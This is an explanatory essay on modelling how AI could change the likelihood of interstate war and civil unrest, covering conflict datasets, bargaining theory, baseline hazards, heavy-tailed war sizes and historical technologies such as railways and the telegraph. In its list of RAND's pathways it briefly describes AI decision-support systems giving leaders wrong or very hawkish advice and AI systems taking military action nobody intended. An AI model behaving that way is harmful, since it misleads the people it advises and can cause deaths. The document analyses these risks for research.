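# AI and the Likelihood of War and Civil Unrest, and How to Represent It in Scenario Models

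## What the model has to represent

Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that imitate aspects of intelligent human behaviour, may change how often states fight each other and how often populations rise against their governments. It could alter which army would win a war, what leaders believe about their rivals, how many people have work and how closely the police can watch a crowd. Some of these changes would make violence more likely, and others would make it less likely. The number of conflicts between states was already at a record high in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states*. Any projection of human well-being decades ahead has to include an assumption about war and unrest, even if it is only that they will continue as before.

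A longitudinal well-being model follows the well-being of populations year by year over a long period. A scenario model works out what follows from several sets of assumptions without claiming that any of them will come true. A modeller interested in AI and conflict combines the two by running the same well-being model under different assumptions about AI. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, provides such assumptions in eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. In one scenario, "Cold War 2", decentralised development of AGI could strengthen the rivals of the United States, especially China. To use this scenario, the modeller has to express in numbers how fast the technology spreads, which states lead, and how much more or less likely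 each kind of violence becomes.

The model moves in yearly steps. It starts each year with every country's population, income, form of government and any conflict under way. From these it computes a hazard for each kind of event, which is the probability that the event begins that year if it is not already under way. One random draw determines whether the event begins, and another determines whether an existing conflict ends. The model then subtracts the deaths and lost income, calculates life satisfaction, and uses the updated country to start the next year. Running each scenario many times gives a range of paths for incomes, deaths and life satisfaction, which the modeller can add up in well-being-years (one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year).

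The model represents AI's influence with a hazard multiplier, the factor by which a scenario raises or lowers a baseline hazard. The effect of a small multiplier accumulates over time. With an invented baseline of 2% a year, the chance of at least one onset in twenty years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A multiplier of 1.5 raises the yearly chance to 3% and the twenty-year chance to about 46%.

### The events and their borders

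The usual definitions of armed conflict and war come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research programme that records organised violence worldwide. UCDP defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict is interstate only if governments are on both sides of the original dispute, so foreign troops joining a rebellion do not make it interstate. A conflict becomes a war when it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and a civil war is a war between a government and an organised opposition within the state.

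Civil unrest covers protests, riots, strikes and uprisings within a state, short of civil war. Civil war involves a more organised opposition. UCDP counts an opposition group only if it has announced a name and uses armed force in pursuit of a stated aim. Violent but informal uprisings fell between the two categories until Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022), in *Violent Political Protest*, created a category for years in which informally organised civilians challenge a state and at least 25 casualties result. Most unrest is much milder. ACLED, which logs protests and political violence event by event, examined over a million demonstrations from roughly the past six years, and its *Raleigh Report* (2026) classifies 88.7% as protests and 11.3% as riots. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases its *Reported Social Unrest Index (RSUI)* on newspapers instead. The index gives the share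 of a country's news articles that concern unrest and, separately, a count of major unrest events. A "hazard of unrest" means something quite different depending on the source, so the modeller has to choose a source before quoting a number.

Unrest can also kill more people than a war. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) gives an estimate of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 deaths, mostly of protesters, in the crackdown on the protests that began in December 2025. That is at least twelve times the threshold for a war, but most of these deaths would not count towards it because UCDP classifies the deliberate killing of unarmed civilians as one-sided violence. Scenario models therefore need a separate parameter for severity, since a model that assigned severity by type of event would have treated the Iranian crackdown as mild.

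*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, since most coups are bloodless. Even specialists can easily mistake other kinds of unrest for coups. Powell and Thyne checked 14 earlier datasets and found 153 supposed coup attempts that were really fighting by insurgents and 43 that were popular protests.

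A scenario model should not combine these events into one index of instability, partly because the hazard of interstate conflict belongs to a pair of states, while the hazards of unrest, civil war and coups belong to a single country. Pairs nearly always suffice for interstate conflict. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, lists only five interstate conflicts since 1946 with more than two primary parties, among them Suez in 1956 and Iraq in 2003. The events also last for very different lengths of time. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites figures showing that 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, whereas 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

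The model has to represent coup risk and civil war risk separately because the same government action can lower one and raise the other. Rulers who fear a coup often build rival armed units to keep the regular army in check. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that having more of these units significantly raised the likelihood of civil conflict in African states. Roessler, in a book reviewed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a similar trade-off, in which bringing excluded ethnic groups into government may lower the risk of civil war but raises the risk that the ruler's partners will stage a coup. If the model combined both risks in a single index, these changes would cancel out and the country would appear calm.

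Bodea, Elbadawi and Houle (2017) argue in *Do Civil Wars, Coups and Riots Have the Same Structural Determinants?* that researchers who study each outcome in isolation miss shared causes, particularly political institutions and ethnic struggles over state power. The paper still studies the outcomes "jointly but distinctly", and a model can do the same with separate hazards that share some inputs. Regime stability, the chance that a government and its form of rule survive a given period, then follows largely from those hazards and does not need a separate one.

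Interstate conflict and war need separate treatment because 25 deaths is the scale of a border clash and 1,000 is the scale of an invasion. AI might make border clashes more common without changing how often invasions happen. One way to model this is with a hazard for conflict and a further probability that the conflict grows into a war.

Yearly time steps suit the data, though yearly counting can miss some conflicts and date the onset of others late. Pettersson's codebook uses the conflict-year as its unit, with a threshold of 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A dispute that kills 30 people between June and September therefore counts as a conflict, but one that kills 30 between November and February may not count in either year. A conflict that restarts after a year or more of inactivity is a new episode. Recorded onset can also come years after the fighting starts. In Eritrea's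 fight against Ethiopia, the first battle-related deaths came in September 1961, but the conflict took three more years to reach 25 in a year. A modeller who estimates hazards from the date a conflict reaches the threshold will date some causes too late.

### Where AI enters

AI can affect war and civil unrest as a weapon, as an adviser, or as a force on economies and politics. Weapons get most of the attention, especially those that pick and attack targets with little human control. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, think this focus is lopsided and want more attention on the "war-room", where leaders decide whether to fight. They see two ways for AI to enter these decisions. The first is automated self-defence, in which a machine in effect starts the fighting, for instance when autonomous vehicles under water or in the air react to one another, or when software responds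 to a cyberattack. The second is a decision-support system, which gathers information or recommends actions while a human makes the decision. Erskine and Miller forecast that a more direct role for AI in decisions on war is "imminent and inevitable", but the evidence behind this forecast is more modest. AI already helps collect and analyse intelligence, and contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks.

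AI also affects the likelihood of war and unrest through its non-military uses, which change growth, jobs, public debate and policing. This route matters most for unrest, and over decades it may also determine which states can afford larger armies. Military and civilian AI differ by use, since the same product can serve both purposes. Erskine and Miller recount that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made agreements that opened models the public uses every day to US government agencies for defence and security work.

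### Why states fight when they could settle

To estimate how any of this affects the risk of war, the modeller needs a theory of why wars happen. The standard theory in political science treats war as failed bargaining, and its best-known statement is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Both sides know beforehand that war destroys lives and wealth, so both would gain by agreeing at once to whatever the war would have settled, without the destruction. The theory therefore has to explain why they sometimes fail to agree.

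Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, say a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A can expect p − a from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Now let A take a share x in peace, leaving 1 − x for B. A prefers this to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer a peaceful split to war whenever x is between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range.

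With p = 0.6 and costs a = b = 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. A split at 0.6 gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, which leaves each better off by the cost it avoids. If A starts with only 0.4, it would rather fight than accept the status quo, but B would rather hand over another 0.1 than go to war. The width of the range is a + b, whatever p is. A stronger A can demand more, and in this model B concedes it. The costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so if A cares little about the territory, a is large even if A expects few casualties.

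To get this result, Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide the stake finely enough. Rational states then go to war only if something stops them from finding or keeping a bargain, and three things could do so.

The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B knows it has a hidden strength and puts A's chance at 0.3. A will not take less than 0.5 and B will not concede more than 0.4, so no split satisfies both. In general, the overlap disappears once the two estimates differ by more than a + b. B could say it is strong, but a weak B would say the same, so A has little reason to believe it.

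Commitment problems arise when a good bargain exists but one side will later have reason to break it, and no authority above states can make it comply. Robert Powell traces several kinds of war to commitment problems, all involving large, rapid shifts in power. People who use the model worry about AGI because it could cause such a shift.

Indivisible stakes are the weakest of the three mechanisms. Some prizes seem to allow no compromise, such as the Spanish throne, the immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, the same as the peaceful split above. The loser would still have to accept the draw, and Robert Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.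 That leaves two mechanisms for a scenario model to represent.

The theory also explains why a model should represent war as a probability. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given crisis leads to fighting is close to random. Fearon deliberately sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the harm, but some of the ways AI could cause a war involve such leaders.

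### Effects in both directions

Zachary Burdette, Karl P. Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND set out six pathways in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). Most of them have a place in the bargaining model:

- Shifts in the balance of power: AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new openings for aggression. This is a rise in p.
- Preventive war: leaders who expect a rival to gain such an advantage attack before it does. This is a commitment problem.
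- Lower costs of aggression: AI cuts the human and material price of fighting. The cost a falls and the bargaining range narrows.
- Destabilised societies: AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders deflect the anger through aggression abroad. The leader gains while the country pays, so this lies outside Fearon's model. In a scenario model it is a link from the hazard of unrest to the hazard of interstate conflict.
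- Accidents: an AI system takes military action that nobody intended and starts or worsens a crisis. No bargaining comes into it, and the modeller has to add the risk separately.
- Distorted decisions: decision-support systems give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice. Their estimates of p, or of the other side's resolve, go astray.

They conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms limit the risk further. This reasoning is plausible for major wars caused directly by AI, but it is much less informative about clashes that kill fifty people, or about a slow route through unemployment and unrest. A modeller also needs a numerical probability, and "unlikely" doesn't provide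 one. If the yearly hazard of a major war were 0.2% (again an invented figure), AI could double it and the war would still be unlikely in any given year.

The bargaining model also allows for AI to lower the risk of war. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that most of the new literature on AI and war deals more with risk and ethics than with bargaining advantages. The clearest advantage would be better information. If improved intelligence raised B's estimate in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.5, B would concede up to 0.6, A would still settle for 0.5, and a bargain would exist again. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems and recommends better measurement of AI capabilities for the same reason. The reasoning also applies to two states assessing each other's arsenals. *AI Will Not Start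 Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, sees AI as valuable for mapping how a crisis could escalate, with the costs and risks of each route, across millions of scenarios where a human staff would examine a handful.

AI might also reduce conflict in more speculative ways. It might make it easier to check that a rival is keeping to an arms agreement, which would ease some commitment problems, or enrich two trading partners so much that both would lose too much by fighting. Within states, AI might remove some causes of unrest. ACLED found that 14.7% of protests over electricity, water, fuel and roads turned violent, so a government that used AI to keep those services running could expect fewer riots.

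Better information can also make war more likely. CSIS points out that a state able to process more information is more likely to spot windows of opportunity. If only one side has the better system and keeps it secret, the two sides' estimates of p can move further apart. The multiplier for a scenario with "better intelligence through AI" could therefore be above or below 1, depending on which states have the systems and what they let their rivals see.

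## Setting a baseline for war and unrest

A modeller needs a baseline hazard before adding any effect of AI. The latest yearly conflict figures are not hazards themselves, but they are an obvious place to start. For 2025, Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen reached the threshold for a war, and eight were between states, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. About 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025, though this figure is easy to misread.

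### What the death toll includes

The 244,600 deaths came from three kinds of violence. About 76,500 people died in one-sided violence against civilians, mainly in Sudan, and about 14,500 died in fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels. The other 153,000 or so died in conflicts involving a state, 62% of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), the yearly overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also gives 153,000 for conflicts involving a state, but it labels the full 245,000 "battle-related deaths". A modeller who took this label literally would overstate battle deaths by 60%, and would count the massacres in Sudan twice if the model had a separate term for attacks on civilians.

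Battle-related deaths include civilians killed in crossfire or bombing. The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) excludes deaths from disease and hunger. When reports conflict and none is clearly more reliable, UCDP generally uses the lower figure, so its totals are closer to a minimum than to a midpoint. UCDP also revises its totals every year. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first put deaths in 2024 at almost 160,000. A year later, the figure for 2024 was 187,000 (NPR, *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*, 2026), about 17% higher.

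### From active conflicts to onsets

The number of active conflicts depends on how often conflicts begin and how long they last. If two begin every year and each lasts one year, two are active at any time. If each lasts five years, ten are active, although the yearly hazard of a new conflict is the same. Since the model has a separate rule for when conflicts end, its baseline should be the number of onsets. Using the active count instead would count duration twice.

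The eight interstate conflicts of 2025 show how much the two counts can differ. NPR lists them as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's conflicts in Syria and Yemen, and the American and British fight against Yemen's Houthis. The Houthis began as a rebel movement, but UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, and they hold Sanaa. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so that war is not an onset in 2025. India and Pakistan have fought on and off since 1947, and whether their 2025 clash was an onset depends on how restarts are counted. Our World in Data's *Number of new conflicts* (2026) counts a conflict only in the year it first began, which excludes restarts. *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) lets users choose among separate markers for restarts after more than 1, 2, 3, 5,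 10 or 20 quiet years.

Restarted conflicts kill people too, so a well-being model should include them. The quiet period required before renewed fighting counts as a new onset should match the model's rule for ending conflicts. If a simulated conflict ends after one quiet year, the one-year marker is the right one. The modeller must also decide whether a country already at war can start another. UCDP offers one onset file that excludes these additional conflicts and others that include them. The choice matters because the 65 conflicts of 2025 took place in only 35 countries, so some had more than one.

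The hazard is then the number of onsets divided by the number of country-years (years summed across all countries) in which an onset was possible. In a hypothetical decade when 40 civil conflicts began and an average of 150 countries were at peace, the hazard would be 40 onsets in 1,500 country-years, or 2.7% per country per year. A single year is too short for this calculation because the number of new wars varies widely, from zero to thirteen a year between 1946 and 2016 according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Global Conflict Trends*.

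For interstate conflict, the unit is a pair of states. The roughly 50 states of 1946 made 1,225 pairs, and 200 states make 19,900. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) found that a new interstate war began somewhere every 1.91 years on average between 1823 and 2003. Spread evenly over today's pairs, that is about 0.003% per pair per year, which is far too high for Bolivia and Latvia and far too low for India and Pakistan. It is better to estimate the world rate first and then divide it among pairs according to borders, rivalries, past fighting and time since the last conflict. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts follow a power law, so very short and very long gaps are both more common than a constant risk would produce. A pair that fought last year is therefore at more risk than one that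 has been at peace for fifty years.

### Why the average war is misleading

War sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that most wars are fairly small and a few account for most of the deaths. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to the data used in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). The 38 interstate wars since 1946 killed an average of 93,334 each, about twelve times that median.

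Clauset's 2019 study uses a power law to describe wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that such a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^−0.53. A war that kills at least ten times as many people is therefore about 30% as likely, since 10^−0.53 ≈ 0.3. Because the deaths rise tenfold while the likelihood falls to 30%, each tenfold range of war sizes adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. If sizes had no upper limit, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite.

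A war's death toll has a limit, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into an analysis of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. They estimated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the record is too short to contain a fair share of the very largest wars.

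Yearly totals have the same problem. Davies, Engström and colleagues report in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* that deaths from organised violence fell from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023, mostly because one war, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, had ended. A trend line through those two years would have been useless as a forecast.

The model should draw a size for each war instead of giving every war the average. Clauset and colleagues offer a method that fits a model with yearly steps. The modeller draws the war's duration and its first-year death toll, then multiplies the toll each year by a random escalation factor taken from past conflicts. In their data, each further year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Simulations without escalation could not reproduce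 the historical record, which suggests that large wars mostly become large by escalating after they begin.

Civil wars need a different setting because very large ones tend to de-escalate, while interstate wars showed no such tendency. Even so, when the team simulated civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most results fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000 battle deaths. I trust the civil war version more than the interstate one, which is based on only 18 multi-year conflicts.

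### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has fallen over the centuries, measured by deaths relative to the population of the time. HumanProgress' *The Long Peace* adds that the number of interstate wars has generally fallen since 1945, even though the number of states has roughly quadrupled.

Much of the dispute is about whether to divide deaths by world population. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people and the Second World War killed 73 million. Scaled to the world population of 2015, the rebellion becomes the larger event, with about 390 million deaths against 230 million. The 13 million figure is doubtful and could be ten times too high. Clauset objects that scaling by world population implies we should expect more violence in Yemen if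 Canada's population grows. A well-being model can use deaths per person to estimate an individual's risk, but it should estimate the hazard of onset from the unscaled number of wars.

On the unscaled numbers, the long peace after 1945 could be luck. Clauset counted the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. They began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and 62% contained a spell at least as long and as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance.

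Other researchers reach similar results using different methods. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the timing of large wars over the past 500 years. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used a simpler test on unscaled war sizes and found no evidence that war had declined or worsened. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that wars had become no less likely to escalate.

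These results do not show that the risk stayed the same, because large wars are so rare that the tests would probably not detect a real fall. Clauset accepts that a modest change could have happened. Nuclear deterrence is one possible cause.

The 2025 figures weaken the claim that conflict between states is dying out, but they provide little evidence about the largest wars. Of the eight interstate conflicts, only the one between Russia and Ukraine killed more than 26,625 people that year. PRIO also links several of the eight to one regional conflict around Israel, Iran and Yemen, so together they are weaker evidence of a worldwide change than eight unrelated conflicts would be.

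A modeller can test both views. Over thirty years, the expected number of wars that are large by Clauset's definition is 2.3 at the rate since 1940 and 4.0 at the rate for the whole period from 1823. At least one such war is very likely at either rate, so the dispute mainly affects the expected number.

### From a yearly hazard to a long-run probability

For rarer events the long-run probability is less obvious. With a yearly hazard h, the probability of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A hazard of 0.5% a year gives 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%, over thirty years. Multiplying 0.5% by thirty gives 15%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for larger hazards. At 3% a year it gives 90%, while the correct answer is 60%.

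The formula can also be rearranged to convert a probability P over T years into an annual probability, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Clauset puts the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43% per century, which is 0.56% a year. This estimate depends heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of the 95 interstate wars in the data that was that large. With about 52 new interstate wars per century, a rough calculation gives a similar chance of 1 − (94/95)⁵², or 42%.

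The baseline for great-power war is harder to estimate, because there may have been no such war since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea. Zero events in the 72 years from 1954 to 2025 would give a hazard of zero, which is not credible. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/74, or about 1.4% a year.

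Experts can sound much more worried. In a survey published in early 2025 by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, about 40% of more than 350 respondents expected another world war within ten years. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability, since someone who put the chance at 45% would answer no. A modeller who treated it as a 40% chance of war within ten years would get a hazard of 5% a year.

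| Basis | Yearly hazard | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset, war as deadly as the Second World War | 0.56% | 16% |
| Laplace's rule, great-power war | 1.4% | 34% |
| Atlantic Council survey, read as a probability | 5% | 78% |

The estimates differ partly because the rows describe different events, and a great-power war could end long before it killed 16 million people. The experts may also know things about current rivalries that a 200-year average leaves out, but a survey answer is hard to check, so the 5% makes more sense as a high variant than as the baseline. Whatever range the modeller chooses, each run should draw one hazard and keep it for the whole period, because drawing a new one every year would average out the uncertainty about the hazard.

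### A baseline for unrest

Unrest has the opposite problem of too many events. GZERO Media's *Who's protesting in 2026?* (2026) cites ACLED's count of more than 23,000 political protests in the United States since President Trump took office in 2025. Most countries are almost certain to have at least one protest in a year, so a hazard only makes sense for events above some threshold of size or harm. The IMF's count of major unrest events provides one such threshold, and Svensson and colleagues use a much higher one of 25 casualties. ACLED's data are better for tracking the number and type of events below those thresholds.

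Event counts do not measure turnout. On one weekend in 2026, an estimated 8 million Americans joined more than 3,300 "No Kings" protests, an average of about 2,400 people each. In a simple tally of events, each of these protests counts the same as a gathering of twenty people.

ACLED reports a steady increase in both protests and riots over about six years, and European Democracy Hub's *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (2026) describes a wave of youth-led protests from Serbia to Nepal, some of which brought down governments. Part of any such rise could come from changes in news coverage. Suppose a country has 1,000 protests every year, and the share that reaches the news grows from 50% to 60%. The dataset then shows 600 protests instead of 500, a 20% increase, even though the actual number hasn't changed. Censorship or the closure of local newspapers would lower the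 count. Better software for finding and translating local news could raise it, so AI might appear to cause unrest when it is only helping researchers find it.

The IMF's index avoids some of this by using the share of articles about unrest, which does not rise just because newspapers publish more. That share still rises if editors become more interested in protests. A modeller can check a trend by using only sources that cover the whole period, or by counting only deadly events, which the press is less likely to miss. If recorded small protests have doubled and deadly ones have not, coverage may have improved, or protests may have become more peaceful.

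### AI in the recent data

AI may already have had a small effect on war and unrest in the most recent years. Armies use it to analyse intelligence, and ACLED mentions local protests against data centres in the United States. The fastest-growing theme in ACLED's data, however, is unrest about migrants and foreigners, which rose from around 2,800 events a year in 2020–2022 to 7,594 in 2025, driven mostly by immigration and deportation in the United States.

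Nobody can yet say how much of the rise in conflict is due to AI. When NPR asked whether American policy had made wars worse, Pettersson replied that UCDP's data could not establish a direct causal link, and the same data are no better suited to isolating AI's effect. If AI has already raised the hazard in 2025, a modeller who multiplies the 2025 hazard by a factor for AI counts the early part of the effect twice.

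One solution is to estimate the baseline from years before AI was in wide use, for example up to 2019, but this also discards recent changes unrelated to AI, such as worsening relations between states. Another is to keep the recent years and define the multiplier relative to the AI of 2025, so that a value of 1 means no further effect. Running the model both ways shows how much the results depend on this choice.

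## What earlier technologies did to the risk of war

Modellers cannot isolate AI's effect in recent conflict data, so to estimate a hazard multiplier they have to look at what earlier technologies did. Railways, the telegraph and nuclear weapons each changed how states fight or negotiate. Political scientists have a general theory of when a new technology makes war more likely, but the evidence for it is mixed.

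### When attack is easier than defence

The theory starts from the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and rivals cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

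An advantage for attack encourages arms races. Suppose, with invented figures, that states A and B can each offset a dollar of the other's arms by spending 50 cents. If A spends a dollar, B responds with 50 cents, A responds with 25 cents, and the race dies out after about two dollars in total. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, each response is larger than the one before. In a crisis, the advantage also rewards whoever moves first. A state that fears an attack does best to strike first, and its rival, which can work this out, has the same incentive.

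If weapons differ visibly, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. A country with only forts and fixed guns cannot invade its neighbours, so they have no need to respond. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell weapons apart** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly secure |
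| **Rivals can tell weapons apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

Military AI probably belongs in the top row, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a drone's software is meant to defend a border or attack across it.

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because of what its leaders believed. They had watched Bismarck's quick victories and expected the next war to be similar, but trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they trusted defence while Germany was working out how to break through it. A scenario for AI therefore needs assumptions about both what the technology does and what leaders believe it can do.

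### Why the theory is hard to test

Even specialists struggle to say whether a weapon favours attack or defence. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, adds that several technologies usually change at once, and that the same technology may favour attack for one state and defence for another. He considers it virtually impossible to measure the overall balance from weapons and doctrines alone.

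In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber challenged the idea that some innovations favour offence and others defence, testing it on railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. Railways can help both sides, although the usual rule of thumb is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. They carry an invading army to the border, but a defender can tear up the track as it retreats and use the rest of the network to bring up reinforcements.

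Fearon inferred the balance between attack and defence from the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition suggest that defence is strong, and short, decisive wars suggest that attack is. The median war involving a great power lasted four years between 1648 and 1789 but less than ten months between 1815 and 1913, so by this measure defence in Europe was stronger in the earlier period. The theory that war is more likely when attack is stronger therefore predicts more war in the later period. But great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period and four times in the later one, or 0.14 wars a year against 0.04. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate had been constant, about ten of the 24 wars would be expected in the later period, and the probability of four or fewer would be about 1%.

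Fearon's explanation is that leaders fear decisive wars. Suppose two states divide a region, and each values a share x at √x, so losing land hurts it more than gaining the same amount would please it. If war is equally likely to give everything to either side, its expected value to each is 0.5, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.25. Each state would accept any settlement that gave it at least 0.25, so the bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 0.75. If total victory, total defeat and an even split are equally likely instead, war is worth 0.57, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.32. The possibility of stalemate thus makes war less risky and peace harder to negotiate, because the bargaining range narrows to between 0.32 and 0.68.

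What happened to rulers who lost wars fits this account. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no major-power monarch lost the throne after a war. From 1815 to 1975, 44% of the regimes that lost a war they had started were violently replaced during it or within three years. But the mass army arrived at the same time as the idea that rulers govern on behalf of the people. Fearon credits both, and four wars are too few to separate their effects.

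Some evidence does support the older theory. Distance generally helps the defender, and of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 in the data Fearon used, 59 were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

Fearon warns against confusing the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. If only one army knows how to use tanks, that army has become stronger, but attack has not necessarily become easier than defence for everyone. In the bargaining model, such a lead moves the bargaining range without narrowing it. The effect of a growing offensive advantage may also change direction. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which states are best off when defence is very strong, but worse off at middling levels of offensive advantage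 than at high ones. The model's measure of welfare includes the cost of arms, so it does not measure the risk of war alone, but the result gives modellers a reason not to assume that each step towards offence does the same harm.

### Railways and the timetables of 1914

Railways changed war by determining how many soldiers could reach a border in the first weeks. In 1870, 462,000 German soldiers faced 270,000 French soldiers on the frontier, according to Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. By 1914, a double line could carry 60 trains a day, up from 12 in 1870.

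Germany's plan for a war on two fronts, the Schlieffen Plan, depended on this speed. Most of the army would travel west, defeat France, and then turn east before Russia was ready. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited shortened Germany's head start. On 24 and 25 July 1914 Russia's leaders decided on secret preparations, and on 30 July they ordered general mobilisation. Germany declared war two days later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen.

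Many historians doubt that leaders had so little control. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Russians knew how risky their early measures were, since they tried to hide them. He also sees mobilisation as part of the bargaining, because the danger of war pressed governments to compromise. Dale Copeland disagrees with him about much else, but also gives the timetables little weight. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, so the order in which armies mobilised is a distraction. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning 1914*, likewise trace the war to the decisions of small groups of leaders. On any of these readings, railways shortened the time for diplomacy in a crisis that had other causes.

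Railways also had a slower effect. In 1913, France and Russia agreed on new lines that would let Russia deploy its army up to 30% faster by 1917–18, which gave German generals a reason to prefer war sooner. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, compares the arms race of 1910–14 with two earlier ones. The race of 1866–70 ended in the Franco-Prussian War, but that of 1887–93 ended peacefully, although the armies already had railways and German generals had similar fears of being overtaken. Bismarck refused the preventive war that his chief of staff wanted, and the generals had no convincing plan for a quick victory. Stevenson concludes that the 1910–14 race was necessary for the war of 1914 but does not explain it alone. This suggests that a scenario model should include an interaction in which a technology that rewards speed raises the hazard mainly when there is already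 a crisis and a plan that depends on moving first.

### The telegraph and the speed of diplomacy

The telegraph cut the time needed to send a message between capitals from days or weeks to hours. In *Under the Wire*, Nickles found that the faster pace of disputes encouraged more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed quickly. CircleID (2014), a website on internet policy, blames the failure of diplomacy in July 1914 largely on diplomats who could not cope with the volume and speed of telegrams. On 29 and 30 July, messages between the Kaiser and the Tsar crossed in transit and added to the confusion.

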